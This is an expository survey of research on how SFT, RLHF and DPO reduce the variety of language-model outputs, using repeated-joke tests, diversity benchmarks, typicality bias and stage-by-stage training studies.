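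Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured how SFT and RLHF affect the variety of a model's output. They produced an SFT model by training LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with human summaries. They then fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons and used it to train the SFT model further with reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1 and measured variety in three ways. The first counts distinct word sequences, the second compares meaning through embeddings, and the third uses another model to check how often sentences contradict or imply each other.

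The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much less varied than the SFT model's on the first two measures, with no meaningful difference on the third. Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with five sizes of OPT, an older family of Meta models. These are the average scores for the largest, which has 6.7 billion parameters (higher means more varied):

| Measure | Same post, SFT | Same post, RLHF | Different posts, SFT | Different posts, RLHF |
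|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct word sequences | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Difference in meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Logical difference | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Sixteen identical summaries would score roughly one sixteenth, or 0.06, on the first measure. The RLHF model scored 0.07, so it wrote nearly the same summary every time, much as ChatGPT did with jokes.

The columns for different posts test Janus's broader idea that an RLHF model drifts toward one kind of text whatever the prompt. Kirk and colleagues found a small drop in variety across posts in LLaMA and called it the first rigorous demonstration of the effect. The largest OPT model shows no such drop, so the evidence for this idea is much weaker than the evidence for repetition on a single prompt.

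They also tried KL penalties with $\beta$ from 0.01 to 1. A stronger penalty led to less varied summaries of a given post, and generally to worse ones, although in theory it should keep the model closer to the SFT model and so preserve more of its variety. The formula for the ideal result of RLHF does not predict this, so the actual training must not have reached that ideal. The result counts against Conjecture's argument that the penalty protects entropy.

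The RLHF models lost variety but wrote better summaries than the SFT models, as judged by GPT-4, both of Reddit posts and of news articles, which were not in their training data. Best-of-16, which samples 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest reward, did even better and kept about as much variety across posts as the SFT model. Kirk and colleagues concluded that the reward model alone could not explain the RLHF model's loss of variety across posts.

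The results are less clear for general instructions, the task closest to what ChatGPT does. Kirk and colleagues ran initial tests on existing models from a project called AlpacaFarm and saw no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF. They suspected that their measures work poorly on long answers. Another possible reason is that the SFT model had learned from answers by text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. If those answers already lacked variety, the SFT model's answers could have lacked it too.

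Kirk and colleagues did not measure the variety of a base model's output, so they could not tell how much had already been lost in SFT. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) measured variety after each step of the training pipeline. One of their models started as Pythia-2.8b, a base model with 2.8 billion parameters, and went through DPO on human comparisons of how helpful answers were, from an Anthropic dataset. They distinguished variety in the model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished texts, as Gwern had in the argument with Conjecture, and found that SFT and the preference step affected the two differently. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites their work as attributing collapse in creative tasks to the preference step. That is evidence that preference training in general reduces variety, but DPO is not the method OpenAI described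 for ChatGPT.

O'Mahony and colleagues also helped make the joke result a stock example. Their abstract on EleutherAI's site, *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, mentions the "infamous observation" that ChatGPT "cannot seem to" tell more than a few jokes. The ICLR version, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, omits this. The remark is fairly accurate for users who simply asked for a joke, but "cannot" is too strong, since ChatGPT told other jokes when Jentzsch and Kersting gave it a topic. The EleutherAI abstract calls the lack of variety in tuned models an anecdotal observation and uses the jokes only to illustrate it, which is more careful than citing them as evidence about RLHF. Researchers who work on variety still cite the joke study, for example in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts* (2026).

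## Where variety is lost, and whether newer models still repeat jokes (2025 to 2026)

In 2025, for a post called *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?*, Hex typed "Tell me a funny joke" into OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three answered with the joke that scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything, which ranked fourth among ChatGPT's jokes in the 2023 study.

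If each model had picked its joke with ChatGPT's 2023 frequencies, all three would have told the same joke less than 1% of the time. This suggests that the newer models favored particular jokes more strongly than ChatGPT had, but one answer from each is weak evidence, and people are more likely to post a test like this when the answers match. The models could also produce other jokes. When Hex asked each for five more, only one joke came up twice, about skeletons that don't fight because they don't have the guts.

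Hex also asked for each model's "#1 fact about the ocean", and all three chose the oxygen it produces. Claude and Gemini listed several other facts in their visible reasoning before choosing that one. People who replied to the post suggested that raters everywhere may like the same few safe answers, and that developers train their models on each other's output.

Axios' *AI asks*, a November 2025 article, describes a test with less agreement. Reporters asked five chatbots for the funniest joke they knew. Claude and Meta AI told the same one, about a man who asks a librarian for a book on Pavlov's dogs and Schrödinger's cat. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each told a different joke. All of these were little stories, whereas nearly all of ChatGPT's jokes in 2023 were a question and an answer. Because each chatbot answered only once, the test can't show how often any of them repeats itself.

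No one appears to have published a large study repeating the 2023 protocol on 2026 models. *HumorGen* (2026), a paper on training models to write jokes, still cites the original study. The best recent evidence on repetition comes from requests for things other than jokes.

### Repetition within and across models

The largest test of recent models used even simpler requests than asking for a joke. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models from more than twenty labs 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each. When asked to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. Two of these answers drawn at random would therefore match at least 21% of the time, compared with about 8% for ChatGPT's jokes. For 28 of the 96 prompts, one answer made up at least 80% of the responses.

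Parikh scored each model by how well its answers could be predicted from those of all the others. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more predictable with successive releases, while the fifth generation of Claude reversed that trend. After accounting for differences between small and large models, Parikh found no overall trend across the major companies.

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues tested longer answers. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and chose 100 for the main experiment. They sampled 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models, at a temperature of 1, and reported 25 of the models in detail. They used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means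 the same.

Random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues warn that this range only gives a sense of the scale, because answers to the same request share a topic and would be fairly similar even if people had written them. A better comparison would be 50 people's answers to the same request.

A sampling method designed to increase variety helped somewhat, but 61% of the pairs stayed above 0.8. The method raises the temperature to 2 and excludes tokens much less likely than the top choice, which avoids the nonsense that Janus got at high temperatures.

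Different models also gave similar answers. Average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model were the most similar pair. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Switching chatbots therefore does little to reduce repetition. Jiang and colleagues couldn't determine why the models were so similar, because the companies don't disclose their training data, but they suggest shared data sources and training on other models' output as possible causes.

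Other studies do compare models with people. Parikh found the models' answers more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories with human data. Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same* reports that commercial models' answers to three standard creativity tests resembled each other more than people's did. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) reports that the factual answers of 27 systems draw on a wider range of claims than three years ago, though the most varied system still trails a web search by nearly 19%.

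### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that a model's strong preference for one good joke over another starts with the people who rate its answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters do the same when judging answers, they will favor the more typical of two equally good ones, a tendency Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias.

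They model it by splitting the reward into two parts:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

The first part is the answer's true quality. The second is the log of its probability under the base model, which stands in for how typical the text is, and $\alpha$ sets how much raters care about that. The last term is noise that doesn't depend on the answer. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal result of RLHF gives

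$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The exponential is the same for all answers of equal quality, so among them the tuned model's probabilities are proportional to the base model's probabilities raised to the power $\gamma$. Suppose a base model produces four equally good jokes 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. With $\gamma = 5$, the tuned model produces them about 79%, 19%, 2.5% and 0.1% of the time. This is the same as lowering the temperature to 0.2. A base model that produced the scarecrow joke only about twice as often as the alligator joke would reach ChatGPT's ratio of 28 to 1 after this tuning.

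Zhang and colleagues tested whether raters have this bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer that was more likely under a base model tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, each with a margin of 0.07.

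These estimates are good evidence that $\alpha$ is above zero, but they don't establish how large $\gamma$ is. Zhang and colleagues used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 20-token joke, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 per token becomes about 0.03 for the whole joke. With $\beta$ at 0.1, and assuming that the reward model uses the same scale as the ratings, $\gamma$ would be only about 1.3. The four jokes would then have probabilities of 44%, 30%, 18% and 7%, so the output would not collapse to a single joke.

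Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. The more typical one may be clearer or better organized, and raters would be right to find it more helpful. Typicality bias is still a plausible way for RLHF to favor old jokes, and it assumes less about the raters than Gwern's explanation, which relied on their taste in verse and on a reward model that can't detect puns.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* summarizes another possible mechanism, proposed by GX-Chen and colleagues (2026). They argue that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty targets a single mode by construction, so collapse can occur without any bias in the ratings.

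### Asking for several jokes at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy requires no further training. The user asks for five jokes, each with a probability, rather than one, and can also tell the model to sample them at random from the full range of possible answers. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. It therefore answers a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but its most typical response to a request for a distribution should resemble the range of jokes it learned from its original training text.

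For example, when asked to name a US state, the model chose California 95% of the time. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for states with probabilities, its average answer closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

For jokes, they took 100 topics from a Reddit forum for dad jokes and collected 30 jokes per topic with each method. They scored variety from 0 to 100 by comparing embeddings, and averaged the scores over several models. Human raters also judged pairs of jokes from three of the methods, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

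| Request | Variety score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| One joke at a time | 30.0 | 1.83 |
| One joke, after step-by-step reasoning | 39.9 | not tested |
| "Tell another joke", in one conversation | 57.6 | not tested |
| Five jokes | 58.8 | 2.93 |
| Five jokes with probabilities | 62.5 | 3.01 |

Asking for five jokes produced nearly 90% of the improvement, and adding probabilities contributed little. Probabilities made more difference for poems, where the score rose from 11.4 for single requests to 18.3 for a list and 21.9 for a list with probabilities.

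The joke scores also don't show whether the model has a larger stock of jokes or repeats a fixed list. Suppose it gave the same five jokes in each of six replies. Of the 435 possible pairs among those 30 jokes, only 75 would be identical, so the model would look much more varied than one that always told the same joke, even though two users who asked for five jokes would get the same five. Counting distinct jokes across many replies, as Jentzsch and Kersting did, would distinguish the two cases.

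### Which stage of training removes variety

Zhang and colleagues also tested their remedy by having Tulu 3 continue poems. Tulu 3 is a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The base model scored 45.4 for variety. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and to 10.8 after direct preference optimization (DPO), or 23.8% of the base model's score. The remedy, asking for several poems with their probabilities, kept the score at about 30, and after DPO the score was 66.8% of the base model's.

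More than two thirds of the loss with ordinary prompts therefore came before any preference training. This fills a gap in the work of Kirk and colleagues, who did not measure the base model. But Karouzos, Tan and Aletras showed in April 2026 that SFT is not always the main cause, using Olmo 3, a family of open models.

For *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, they compared three lines of Olmo 3 that start from the same base model, which has 7 billion parameters. The Think line learned to reason step by step from about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. The Instruct line continued from the first stage of Think, with about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources and no written-out reasoning. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The third line, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The researchers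 sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from summaries to mathematics, and measured differences in meaning. These are the average changes, as percentages of the base model's variety:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, which had little left. Instruct had regained some variety during SFT, even though it started from the narrowed Think model, which suggests that broader training examples can partly reverse a collapse. Both lines ended up at about the same level, so the data affected when variety disappeared more than how much was left.

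The RL-Zero result doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as a cause of lost variety. RL-Zero's rewards came from automatic checks, such as whether an answer to a math problem was correct, and not from human raters, and it had no reward model that could learn to favor familiar text. It also had no KL penalty, so it doesn't test GX-Chen's theory. RL-Zero models kept their variety partly because they learned less. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school math problems, compared with 93% for Think.

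A judge model preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety but won only about half of the comparisons. In the Think line, wording became more varied while meaning became less varied, so the models told much the same story in different words. This supports Gwern's earlier objection to measuring next-token entropy.

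On tasks with a correct answer, some of the loss of variety was an improvement, because the tuned models made a narrower range of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one coding test, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. Jokes have no correct answer to check against, though many of a base model's extra jokes may not be funny.

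SFT can also produce the familiar jokes without a preference stage. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) trained the base model Mistral-12B on a public set of example answers, then asked it ten times for a funny joke. It told a joke about a chicken at a séance ("to get to the other side") four times, the atoms joke three times, and the playground chicken joke from ChatGPT's list once. When they modified the training loss to give more weight to rare patterns in the examples, the model told more varied jokes, but some made no sense, such as one in which firefighters fight "because they have nine lives".

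This doesn't rule out RLHF as the original source, because the example answers in the Alpaca dataset came from text-davinci-003, an RLHF model. The SFT examples for Olmo 3 also came from models that had already gone through post-training. The largest loss occurring at SFT therefore shows where the trained model lost variety, but not what first removed it from the answers used to train it. To test whether SFT itself reduces variety, researchers would need to run it on varied answers written by people.

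### Can a user get the variety back?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning after training is over. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' results, in which prompts recovered two thirds of the base model's variety on poems. But the Olmo study tried only one change at inference time, stopping the Think models from reasoning before they answered. Variety barely changed, and accuracy fell by up to 32 percentage points. This is good evidence that the reasoning format didn't cause the collapse, but little evidence about whether other prompts would help. The researchers didn't try asking for several answers at once.

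The two results are compatible if training changes a model's default answer but leaves it able to give many others. Hex's models behaved this way when they followed one shared joke with 15 that barely overlapped. The recovery on poems was still incomplete, and restoring the remaining third of the variety may require a change in training.

### When a model is too varied

The right amount of variety depends on what the model is supposed to represent. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) calculate the chance that two answers to the same prompt match, both for a model and for a target group of people. The same calculation gives one in 13 for ChatGPT's jokes. They then divide the model's figure by the people's. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself too much, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied, which they call over-dispersion.

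They tested four small chat models on questions from three large opinion surveys. Three of the four had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, they measured the similarity of whole programs. The ratios there ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied solutions than people did. After enough fine-tuning on human answers, ratios above 1 fell toward 1 and ratios below 1 rose toward it.

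The training data explains why this result differs from the losses from SFT in Tulu and Olmo. Skobelev and colleagues trained on answers from the population whose variety they wanted to match. An assistant usually learns from examples by a few writers or models, and if it imitates them well, it will be about as narrow as they are. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap in matching probability is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, where the divergence measures how far the model is from the target. This guarantee is weak for jokes, since a divergence of 0.01 still allows a gap of 0.1, which is larger than ChatGPT's entire matching probability of 0.077.

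### A narrow default or a lost ability

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of narrowing. Default collapse means a model nearly always takes one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify any. Loss of steerability means it can no longer take another perspective when a user asks. The joke study mostly measured default behavior, though its few trials with a set topic suggest that ChatGPT was still partly steerable.

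Dierking and colleagues tested whether training causes both. They trained models to prefer one side on questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one that favors the individual and one that favors the group. With SFT, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they also became worse at giving the opposite answer when told to. The same two effects appeared with RLHF and DPO, and a weaker KL penalty made the loss of steerability worse. The training was deliberately one-sided, so the results show what such training can do, but they don't measure how steerable any commercial chatbot is.

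The models usually failed because they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested perspective. Much less often, they identified the matching answer but did not give it. When Dierking and colleagues trained them only to identify the matching answer, the models regained much of their steerability, and their default answers stayed mostly the same.

They propose changing the default itself with a training objective that specifies how often each perspective should appear across a model's answers. Another model labels the perspective of each answer, and training moves the share of each perspective toward its target. In their experiments, this brought the default closer to the target on one value while the model's reward on another still improved. The objective depends on how often the model has given the same kind of answer, whereas the standard reward scores each answer in isolation.
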